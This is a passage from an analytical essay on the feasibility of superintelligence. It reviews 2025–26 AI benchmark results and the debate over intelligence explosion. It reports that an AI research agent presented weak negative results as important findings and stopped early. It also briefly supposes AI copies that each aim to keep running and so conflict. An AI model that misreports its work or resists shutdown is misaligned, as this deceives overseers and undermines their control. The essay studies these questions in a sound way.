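Henrich argued that small populations can lose skills. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia about 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's few thousand people had one of the simplest toolkits anthropologists have recorded. They made no bone tools and did not eat fish, although archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones at older Tasmanian sites.

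In his 2004 model, all learners try to copy the most skilled person. The typical learner falls short by an amount α. Results vary, on a scale β, so an occasional learner does better than the teacher. In a population of N people, average skill changes each generation by

β(ln N + 0.577) − α.

A larger population is more likely to contain someone who improves on the teacher, and the next generation can copy that person. Keeping a skill from declining takes about 620 people if α is seven times β, and about 4,550 if α is nine times β. An isolated population would therefore lose the skills that are hardest to copy but keep the easy ones.

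Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues argued in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that the model works only under implausible conditions. Learners must be able to find and copy the best person in the whole population, but in many small societies children learn mainly from their parents. Vaesen and colleagues also cited studies of hunter-gatherers that found no link between population size and tool complexity. Tasmanians may have stopped making some tools because they no longer needed them.

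Henrich and several colleagues replied that other evidence supports the link. For example, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared ten island societies in the Pacific and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. Ten societies are too few to confirm the link, and the objections make Tasmania weak evidence for the model. The objections weaken Henrich's broader claim much less, because the manioc case does not depend on population size.

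### Natural selection as a designer

Natural selection has an even wider range than culture, and no person takes part in it. Organisms vary and pass on some of their differences, and those with helpful differences leave more offspring. Over almost four billion years, it has produced eyes, wings, immune systems and human brains. Engineers cannot yet build even a bacterium from simple chemicals.

Chemists sometimes use selection when they don't know enough to design what they want. In 1993 Frances Arnold reported evolving an enzyme to work in a solvent that normally disables it. She made random mutations, kept the best variants and repeated the process. One third-generation variant worked 256 times as well as the original and had ten mutations, a combination nobody could have worked out in advance. Arnold chose the goal, whereas natural selection has no goal and favours whatever leaves more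 descendants.

Natural selection is also very slow. A mutation that gives its carriers 1% more offspring has only about a 2% chance of spreading to a whole population instead of dying out. In a population of 10,000, spreading takes roughly 1,800 generations, or about 46,000 years for humans. Many mutations can spread at once, so a species can change faster than these figures suggest, but still far more slowly than an engineer can revise a design.

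Natural selection also lacks foresight, so it does not favor a change that would be useful only after several others. In a giraffe, the nerve that controls the voice box runs from the brain down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart, and comes back up. The route was short in the giraffe's fish-like ancestors and grew longer as necks did. An engineer would connect the brain directly to the voice box, but small mutations cannot easily move the nerve to the other side of the artery.

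## General-purpose AI models in 2025 and 2026

A general-purpose AI model uses one trained network to write programs, arguments about housing policy and mathematical proofs, whereas AlphaZero and MuZero needed a separate network for each game. Companies and sciences cover as many subjects, but only by combining the work of many specialists. General-purpose models are therefore the first single systems that might outperform the best humans in many fields.

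Most of these models are large language models. Developers first train a network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which gives it some knowledge of almost everything people write about. They then train it on problems whose answers a computer can check, adjusting it to make successful attempts more likely. Programming and mathematics have many such problems, which helps explain why models do so well at both.

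### Programming and mathematics

At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer and have five hours to solve twelve problems. The best of the 139 teams at the 2025 finals solved eleven. With the same time limit, an OpenAI system solved all twelve, and a Google DeepMind system solved ten, including one that no student team solved. The contest checks that each program is correct by running it on hidden test data.

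However, the companies did not disclose how much computing power they used, and the best student teams are not the best programmers in the world. In July 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat another OpenAI system in a ten-hour contest for elite competitors, though newer models might well beat him.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, took place in the same month. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42. That was enough for a gold medal, which about a tenth of the contestants won, but five contestants had perfect scores.

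Models improved quickly after that. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that the research institute Epoch AI collected from professional mathematicians. When the set appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected version of the set, and it later solved the last one.

These problems come from many branches of mathematics, so few mathematicians could solve more than a handful of them. But whoever wrote a problem can presumably solve it. The problems ask for a definite answer that a computer can check, so a model may sometimes find a pattern and answer correctly without being able to prove the answer. Astra's score is good evidence that it can solve a wider range of hard problems than any one mathematician, but not that it is the best in each branch.

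Unsolved problems allow a more direct comparison, since the specialists who tried them have failed. OpenAI credits a model with lowering the bound on prime gaps to 186. It also claims that an unreleased model has settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million Millennium Prize. The prize's rules require at least two years of scrutiny after publication. Even if every such claim holds up, a company can try a model on thousands of problems and announce only the successes. A few solved problems show that a model sometimes does what no human has done, but calling it a better mathematician would also require counting its failures.

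### Persuasion

The models' success at persuasion is more surprising because persuasion has no exact answer that a computer can check. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group had a neutral chat instead. The human persuaders included the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later experiments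 added professional canvassers and coaching for the debaters.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points, compared with the control group | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the persuasiveness of each of the 275 people in the first two experiments, including four world champion debaters. The highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

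The AI's advantage came from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, it only tied with the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones.

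In Bostrom's terms, this looks like a speed advantage rather than a quality advantage. The model does not seem to understand people better than a champion debater does. But a campaign that persuades people by text benefits from the model's speed as well as its arguments, so the model is superhuman at this task when it works at its normal speed.

In the fourth experiment, AI also raised more money than the canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, increased it by 21.3 pence.

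Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The participants were paid volunteers chatting with strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced negotiators, politicians or salespeople. These professionals might do better than debaters, and many of them work face to face.

### Forecasting tournaments

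On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of people and programs had entered the contest, which is held on the forecasting website Metaculus. The questions covered subjects such as the oil price, a hantavirus outbreak and limits on building data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning AI in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

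Liang's program, like its rivals, relies on large language models. A typical AI forecaster splits a question into parts, has several models search for evidence, and combines their estimates. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a human forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen describes how its program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and checked Vatican newsletters for another. The program can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

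He nevertheless calls the tournament successes "more like exhibition results". Entrants earn the most points by staying close to the right answer for the longest time, which suits a program that can forecast every question immediately and update its forecasts every day. The human entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between bots and its Pros, whom it selects for their excellent records. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten Pros beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If an event happens, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave it and p is the Pros' probability. The last column of the table shows what each average score would mean for an event that happened after the Pros gave it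 70%.

| Tournament | Bots' average score against the Pros | Equivalent forecast by the bots |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The Pro and bot teams are now about equal, but the best individuals are still human. Four of the ten Pros scored higher than every individual bot in summer 2026. Such rankings depend partly on luck, but Pros also took nine of the top ten places in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, worse than a small, selected team, which matches the pattern among fantasy soccer players.

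### Whether AI has caught up with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites.

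The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to compare forecasts of different events and adjust statistically for how hard those events were to predict. It planned to collect new predictions from them in autumn 2026. Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that there is none, especially when the estimates are this uncertain.

Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous critic, found another problem with the market questions. Entrants see the market's current price before they forecast, so they can score well by copying it. Dominus checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found none that reliably beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their near-tie may therefore show only that both stayed close to a good price, and it is weak evidence about which would forecast better without seeing a price.

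Trading profits would be better evidence, and some AI companies claim to have made them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that one founder's program turned $35 into about $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder said that his company had beaten the stock market by 25%. The blog's author believed both founders, though he had no evidence beyond their statements when he wrote. A lucky gambler who kept staking everything on unlikely events could also multiply $35 more than 50,000 times, and the many who lost their money would get no publicity. Hindustan Times reports a smaller gain for the company FutureSearch, whose $100,000 on Kalshi grew by 6% between June and September.

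In November 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concluded that AI now equals or beats top humans at standard forecasting questions, but that harder kinds remain open. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as what will happen if a government adopts a policy, and found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. Forecasts for several decades ahead are even harder to assess, because the outcomes won't be known until then.

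AI forecasters and the best human forecasters also keep underestimating progress in AI. In summer 2026 they put the chance that an AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year at 5%. One surprise is weak evidence, but according to Astral Codex Ten they have underestimated progress every year. If so, an outsider could improve their forecasts just by expecting faster progress, so they are not efficient on this subject in Yudkowsky's sense.

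### Unfamiliar games and office work

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns something new. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation puts the system in a simple game without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve essentially all of the games. GPT-6 Astra scored either 99.9% or 62.7%, depending on the software that connected it to the test.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the standard software erases the model's reasoning after every move, so that the foundation can compare different companies' models on equal terms. The other version lets Astra keep its reasoning between moves. People remember what they have just tried, so the higher score seems fairer for comparing Astra with humans, though the lower one seems fairer for comparing it with rival models.

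With its memory intact, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it used an average of 51.7% fewer moves. This shows that Astra is better than a typical person who is new to the games, but not whether it is better than the best human player.

Astra is less reliable at ordinary computer work. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, it completed 72.6% of the tasks and took about 40 minutes for each. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 65.7% and took 75 minutes for each. Astra also scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating a process with several steps. These are OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI also says that Astra found two previously unknown security flaws in Google's V8 browser engine.

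METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task a model can complete, which percentages like these do not show. It records how long skilled people need for various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, that length was about 12 hours. But Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on why people hesitate to call GPT-6 generally intelligent, points out that it falls to 70 minutes at an 80% success rate.

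METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and T is the length at which the chance is one half. With T at 12 hours and an 80% chance at 70 minutes, b is about 0.6. The model would then succeed 90% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 18 minutes. A competent employee is usually expected to do much better than that on a job of 18 minutes, although the comparison is rough because METR's people sometimes failed too.

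METR also warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because it has few tasks that long. It could estimate only that the figure for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, was at least 16 hours. So METR's figures can't confirm that the best models can do weeks of work unaided.

Mistakes that would be harmless in a test can accumulate in a business. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved employees' leave requests without question, and lost $62,000 in four months. Human owners of new shops often lose money too, but a careful owner would probably have noticed that the rent was late.

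### Research that has no answer key

Scientists rarely know in advance what a correct result looks like, so research is a harder test than a set of problems with known answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out long tasks) the central question from each of two AI papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, extra computing power for experiments and full internet access. It could not look up the papers' findings because they were unpublished.

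The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would. They gave one of its papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering without help and proposed ideas much like their own. But it tested those ideas on small datasets that it had made or picked by hand, then presented weak negative results as important findings.

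The agent responded just as poorly to criticism. It sent its drafts to AI reviewers, who found many of the faults that human reviewers later identified, but it added warnings to the text instead of redesigning the experiments. Within ten hours it had given up its most ambitious goals in both projects, and it never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. It finished with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, almost all the same problems appeared.

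The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample, and the experiment predates Astra. Other AI-written papers have passed anonymous peer review, but that is also an imperfect test. When NeurIPS gave the same submissions to two separate committees, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and report only those accepted.

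Kirgis and colleagues held the agent to a lower standard than matching the best human scientist. It had to produce work that a strong conference would accept, as thousands of researchers do every year, and it failed both times. The agent had only six days, while the original researchers spent months, but it did not use all six.

### Broad knowledge and deep knowledge

A model that knows more than any person may still lose to a specialist in every subject, and a single total score can hide this. Suppose an exam covers a hundred subjects, and each subject has a specialist who scores 95% in it and 20% in each of the others, and so averages 20.75%. A model that scores 80% in every subject has almost four times the average of any specialist, although it loses to a specialist in each subject.

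Broad knowledge is still valuable. A lawyer with a question about chemistry may not know a chemist, and a forecaster may not read Amharic. Some problems also need facts from several fields that no single person knows. But deep knowledge includes things that specialists seldom write down, such as which experiments are worth doing and when to abandon one. The agent's failures in Kirgis and colleagues' study mostly involved this kind of knowledge.

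Test scores can overstate a model's depth for other reasons too. A question may resemble one in the model's training data, or a company may publish only its best results. Test questions also tend to have short, checkable answers because those are easy to mark, and companies train their models on the same kind of problem. Models therefore probably have their greatest advantage on the tasks that are easiest to measure.

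Nor do the successes all belong to one system.

| Task | AI system | Human opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC 2025 | GPT-5 combined with an experimental OpenAI model | the best student teams | AI won |
| Persuasion by text | several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | elite debaters | AI won |
| Donations by text | Claude Opus 4.6 | professional canvassers | AI won |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Jeffrey Liang's program | whoever entered | AI won |
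| Metaculus tournament, summer 2026 | the ten best bots | ten Pros | about equal |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | typical testers | AI used fewer moves |

A list of twenty victories over the best humans could come from twenty systems that each won at one task, so it would not show that any single system has broad ability. This objection is stronger for forecasting, where developers build special software around several models, than for persuasion, where researchers used ordinary models with a suitable prompt. It is also weaker for language models than for game-playing programs, because a new language model usually keeps most of its predecessor's abilities. Astra would probably do well at every task in the table. But nobody has tested one unchanged model on all of them against the best human in each, so the claim that a single system outperforms every human across many domains remains unproven.

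### The dispute over general intelligence

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" when the company launched Astra on 3 September 2026. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that AGI had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The term no longer has legal consequences in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and Siegler concludes that it is now a marketing term.

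Others were less cautious. ynet's *מנכ"ל אנבידיה ומדעני OpenAI קובעים פה אחד* reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, called Astra a sign that the AGI era had arrived. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that such systems fully exceed human intelligence on a range of complex cognitive tests. ynet says that Nvidia sells the expensive machines on which the models run, and that people with a commercial interest also built the tests. The claim about the tests is only partly right, because independent groups designed ARC-AGI-3, ForecastBench and the persuasion experiments.

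Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science and related fields and have no product to sell, also argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that general intelligence is already here. They thought it unreasonable to expect a machine to be perfect or to know every subject, because no human meets either standard.

The answer depends largely on the definition. OpenAI's Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra does not seem to meet that standard, since by OpenAI's figures it fails two-fifths of realistic office tasks, and much valuable work is physical. According to Huxiu, Google DeepMind looks at a system's profile across cognitive abilities, while Anthropic emphasises how much a system speeds up research.

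In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a more exact definition of AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They listed ten abilities, including reasoning, reading and memory, and gave each 10% of the total score. GPT-5 scored less than 60% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. The researchers warned that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia that made it useless for many jobs.

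People who define AGI differently can keep disagreeing about any machine, however capable, so their disagreement doesn't show that AGI has not arrived. Huxiu argues that it does, because nobody would dispute the real thing. All of these definitions require less than outperforming every human across many domains. A system that matched a well-educated adult at everything would count as an AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, even if it didn't beat the best human at any task.

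François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Astra's fast learning in ARC-AGI-3 is impressive on that measure, but the foundation that runs the test says that closed, rule-bound games cannot prove general intelligence. Huxiu says that Astra invented a notation to keep track of unfamiliar games but lost it when each task ended. A person would use a helpful notation again in the next game and might teach it to someone else.

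## What the examples show about the feasibility of superintelligence

Nobody has shown that a single system beats the best humans across many domains, but people use the partial examples to argue about what engineers could build. Some infer from companies and chess programs that human ability is not an upper limit, while others infer from the same systems' weaknesses that superintelligence is impossible or could arrive only slowly. Most of these arguments depend on an unstated premise.

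### Whether individual ability is a ceiling

The argument from companies and sciences runs as follows.

1. Some aggregate systems do certain tasks better than the best individual can.
2. If anything does a task better than the best individual, that person's ability is not the limit of what is possible.
3. Therefore, individual human ability is not a ceiling.

Both premises are true, but they support the conclusion only for tasks at which some system has already outperformed the best individuals. Aggregate systems have done so at work that many people can divide, such as designing an airliner or lowering the bound on prime gaps. Chess engines have done so at a largely serial task, though one with exact rules and unlimited practice. No example clearly shows this for serial work that lacks a good measure of success, such as directing a company's strategy for ten years or forming a new theory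 of physics. The best individuals could still be near the limit of possible performance at such work.

A large firm also puts far more thought into a task than one person can. Its success shows what extra resources can do, but it doesn't show that one mind could be better than a human mind. To extend the argument from firms to machines, we have to assume that software could do each employee's job equally well, including working with colleagues. Ten thousand copies of that software could then at least match the firm. Genewein and colleagues similarly think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AIs.

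How far anything can exceed the best human depends on the task. The researcher Katja Grace calls this room for improvement "headroom" in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a 2022 essay on whether AI threatens humanity's existence. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, because people already play it perfectly, and forks have little, because they are nearly as good as forks can be. Weather forecasting may have little because it is too hard. If forecast errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend forecasts by only about twenty days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Grace expects more headroom where people use clumsy methods, such as multiplying large numbers in their heads. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but says this isn't obvious.

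### Whether the lack of an example is evidence

No existing system exceeds humans at everything. This supports the opposite conclusion, that none can, only if such a system would probably exist by now if it were possible.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that such a system is possible. Failing to find one should lower her estimate to about 9% if a possible system had a 90% chance of existing already, but only to 47% if that chance was 10%. For arrangements of people, 90% seems closer. Rulers and owners have had centuries and strong incentives to try different kinds of organisation, so their failure is fair evidence that rearranging people is not enough. Computers have existed for about eighty years and general-purpose AI models for only a few, so the lack of an example is much weaker evidence against them.

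The lack of a precedent is a poor reason to rule out superintelligence, because the human species had no precedent either. A few million years ago, no species had outperformed the others across a very wide range of tasks, and an observer could have concluded that none ever would. Humans now fly faster than birds, live in almost every climate and have walked on the Moon. They still run more slowly than cheetahs and have a weaker sense of smell than dogs, so their lead is in what they can achieve, not in every natural ability. This one case does not show that another such jump will happen.

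People disagree about how much of the human lead comes from individual intelligence. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes the same point in *AGIs as collectives* (2020) by comparing humans with chimpanzees. He argues that no single human was clever enough to take over the world, but cultural evolution made millions of humans together far more capable than any one of them.

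Alice and Bob have the same kind of brain, so comparing them shows only the effect of culture. To see the effect of the brain, we need to hold culture fixed. Around 1950, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home like a child, and she learned to say about four words. Her vocal tract was part of the problem, but no chimpanzee raised among people has learned to read a newspaper or do algebra either. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) tested about a hundred chimpanzees and a hundred children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on questions about space, quantity and cause, but on tests of learning from others and understanding their intentions, the children got about 74% right and the chimpanzees about 36%. The experimenters were human, which may have put the chimpanzees at a disadvantage.

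This suggests that individual humans have a special ability to learn from each other, and that culture multiplies the effect of that ability. The human lead therefore can't easily be divided into a share that comes from individual brains and a share that comes from culture.

Grace concludes from Alice and Bob that an AI only as clever as one person would achieve almost nothing without access to culture. In Grace's view, even with access, an AI twice as clever as any person would not have technology twice as good, because each person adds so little to the shared culture. For example, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though it recruited the mathematician John von Neumann.

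Grace allows an exception for problems that people can't divide among themselves. Suppose the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10. Humanity as a whole can't solve a 10 either, so the first AI to solve one would outperform everyone together while being only slightly better than the best individual. Grace also guessed that AI would be better than people at absorbing what humanity has written down. The breadth of current language models supports her guess, although they still lack much of the knowledge that specialists never write down.

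### Which human limits software could escape

Human groups often do no better than their best member at tasks that can't be divided. One explanation is that people talk slowly, cannot redesign their brains and want different things. If software doesn't have these limits, a group of AIs or one very large AI might succeed where human groups fail. The argument depends on how much each of these advantages would help.

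Speed is the most important advantage, because no organisation can get it by hiring more people. *Superintelligence 5* gives Bostrom's estimates that digital components work ten million times as fast as neurons and send signals about two million times as fast. These figures compare components rather than the speed of thought, since a language model needs billions of calculations to produce one word. Still, current models write much faster than people.

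In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times as fast while their computers do not. He thinks progress might be only fifty times as fast, because the researchers would still have to wait for their experiments, though they would choose smaller ones. By Amdahl's formula, a fiftyfold gain means that about 2% of the original work takes just as long however fast the researchers think. If that share were 10%, the gain would be just under tenfold. Speed also can't make up for bad judgement, as with the AI agent that wrote two rejected research papers and had hours left when it stopped.

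Developers can copy a trained model in the time it takes to copy a file, so they don't have to train each copy separately. A human scientist now takes about thirty years to start contributing, and her children have to learn the same things from the beginning. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers can also copy a model's memories, pause it and restore it from a backup.

Running many copies takes computing power, but that is getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware improves by a factor of 1.5, investment in it grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms improve by a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these come to about 11, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective computing power would increase ten-billionfold over ten years. Even if investment stopped growing, they expect costs to fall by a factor of four each year, so a job that costs $1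 billion today would cost just under $1,000 after ten years. They warn that these trends may not last and that more advanced systems may each need much more computing power.

Copies also share their mistakes. If a thousand identical forecasters are all right about the same 60% of events, combining their forecasts still gives only 60% accuracy. Developers can train copies to become different specialists, but the copies then have less in common, which makes it harder to combine what they learn. Copies may also have conflicting goals. For example, two copies that each aim to keep running will conflict if only one can run. *AGIs as collectives* suggests that a group of AIs would probably pursue goals less consistently than a single equally capable AI, because its members may have different goals. Competition between members could also push the group in a direction that none of them chose.

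Shared memory would let software combine information that many human teams fail to combine. In the experiment on choosing a job candidate, crowds of about 30 people rarely put together the test results that each member held. Software could merge those results before any discussion. Copies of a network could also share what they learn. Each copy can calculate how its connections should change after a new experience. Developers can then average these changes and apply them to every copy, so that each one learns from the experiences of all the copies.

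However, a slow connection may have benefits. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by Neil Lawrence that people need good mental models of the world and of each other because they can exchange so little information. Machines that can send everything might never form such models. Training on human writing seems to give machines some of our abstractions anyway, but it is unclear whether it gives them enough. Fast connections also do not guarantee good teamwork, since some present AI teams have done worse than their own expert member.

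Being editable is the advantage that people lack most completely. An engineer can change a copy of a program, compare it with the original and discard the worse one. Ngo thinks a group of AIs could easily change how its members work together, but expects the parts of a single AI to be harder to rearrange because training has fitted them tightly to each other. He thinks this tight fit is also why a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. A commenter on his post saw no evidence that an AI's internal structure must be hard to change.

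Being able to edit something does not mean knowing which edit will help. Ngo mentions that when a group is trained, a member who starts to learn a new skill may at first get in the others' way, which lowers the group's score. Training then teaches that member to stop, even if the skill would eventually have helped everyone.

Other limits would remain for any software. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however quickly someone analyses the results. A particle that no detector has recorded leaves no data to study. Some calculations have to happen in order, and finding the best solution to certain problems takes more computing power than anyone could ever build. Grace describes a scenario in which AI has little headroom in many fields, and science speeds up enormously only where thinking was the main constraint, which excludes medicine.

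Slow talk and divided aims also don't explain every failure of human groups. The crowd that played Anand lost partly because most voters liked the same bad move, and faster discussion among people who make the same mistake might not have helped. An AI would need better judgement to avoid such errors, and speed and copying do not directly provide it. The argument gives good reason to think that software could do better than human groups, particularly at long chains of reasoning, but it doesn't show how much better.

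### Chollet on civilisation as the problem-solver

François Chollet, who later created the ARC tests, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. An intelligence explosion is a process in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until the result is far beyond human ability. Chollet's argument that this is impossible has three main premises.

1. Intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving a brain alone can't raise it very far.
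2. Civilisation as a whole solves hard problems such as designing AI, and no individual does.
3. Civilisation has been improving its own problem-solving for a long time, but only at a steady pace, because new bottlenecks keep appearing.

He concluded that advanced AIs will contribute to this steady progress, just as books and computers did, and will not produce an explosion.

In support of the first premise, Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when we average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world has patterns, so some methods work across far more of it than others. He used predictions of a coin to illustrate this. A fixed rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is right only for one kind of biased coin. Laplace's rule of succession learns from experience instead. After M heads and N tails, it gives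 the next toss a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

A simple program that estimates the chance of heads from past coin flips starts at 50%, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about 67%. It can adjust to a coin with any bias, but it misses the pattern in a sequence such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails. A person notices that pattern, and so is a more general predictor, even though no person is good at predicting every imaginable sequence. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore doesn't rule out one system being more general than another. Chollet also wrote in 2017 that all the AIs of the time were extremely specialised, which was fair then but doesn't describe a model that can write programs and argue about housing policy.

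Chollet added that children who grow up without human contact never develop normal intelligence. Yudkowsky compared this with eyesight, which doesn't develop properly in an animal raised in the dark. Light was reliably present as eyesight evolved, so there was no selection for a visual system that develops without it. The comparison shows that children need culture, but not how much of their ability comes from it or how long a machine would need to absorb it.

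Chollet thought that if intelligence mattered so much, the most intelligent people would achieve far more than others, and they don't. Yudkowsky answered that all humans have nearly the same mental machinery. If a new ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Einstein therefore can't have had a new mental organ, and we can infer little from his life about a mind with a different design. On some scales, though, the human range is fairly wide. Grace notes that about 2,000 Elo points separate the best and worst chess players, while amateurs are, by rough guesses, 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random.

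Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero as evidence against the second premise. People had studied Go for thousands of years, and the program surpassed them all after three days of playing itself. So an individual system can sometimes get much further than civilisation, and Chollet needed to explain why designing AI is different. One plausible explanation is that a Go program gets immediate feedback on whether it has won, while a researcher may wait months to learn whether an idea works. Another is that civilisation built the program and its processors. The example therefore refutes a general rule that no single system can outdo civilisation, but it does not show that a single AI could do AI research faster than everyone else combined.

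The third premise matters most. Yudkowsky objected that the world economy has grown exponentially and not in a straight line, though he broadly agreed that science had not sped up recently, and blamed bureaucracy. But steady growth has depended on ever more researchers, because each advance takes more work than the last, and AI could change the supply of researchers. Let A be the level of technology and R the amount of research, and suppose that technology grows at the rate

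(dA/dt) / A = R × A^(−β),

where β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If people do the research and their number grows by 4% a year, technology eventually grows by 4%/β a year, or 2% if β is 2. This is Chollet's steady progress. If AI does the research and R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(1−β). It keeps increasing if β is less than 1, stays constant if β is exactly 1, and falls if β is greater than 1.

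So we can't predict from past progress alone what would happen once AI does most of the research. Bloom and colleagues estimated β at about 3 for the American economy but only 0.2 for computer chips. The formula also assumes that research needs only researchers, but a shortage of electricity or laboratories could slow it whatever β is. Genewein and colleagues say frictions like these usually turn explosive growth into an S-shaped curve, but that nobody knows when they would take effect in AI research. Chollet was right to expect bottlenecks, but he did not show that they would appear before AI had far outperformed every human.

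### Grace's objection about corporations

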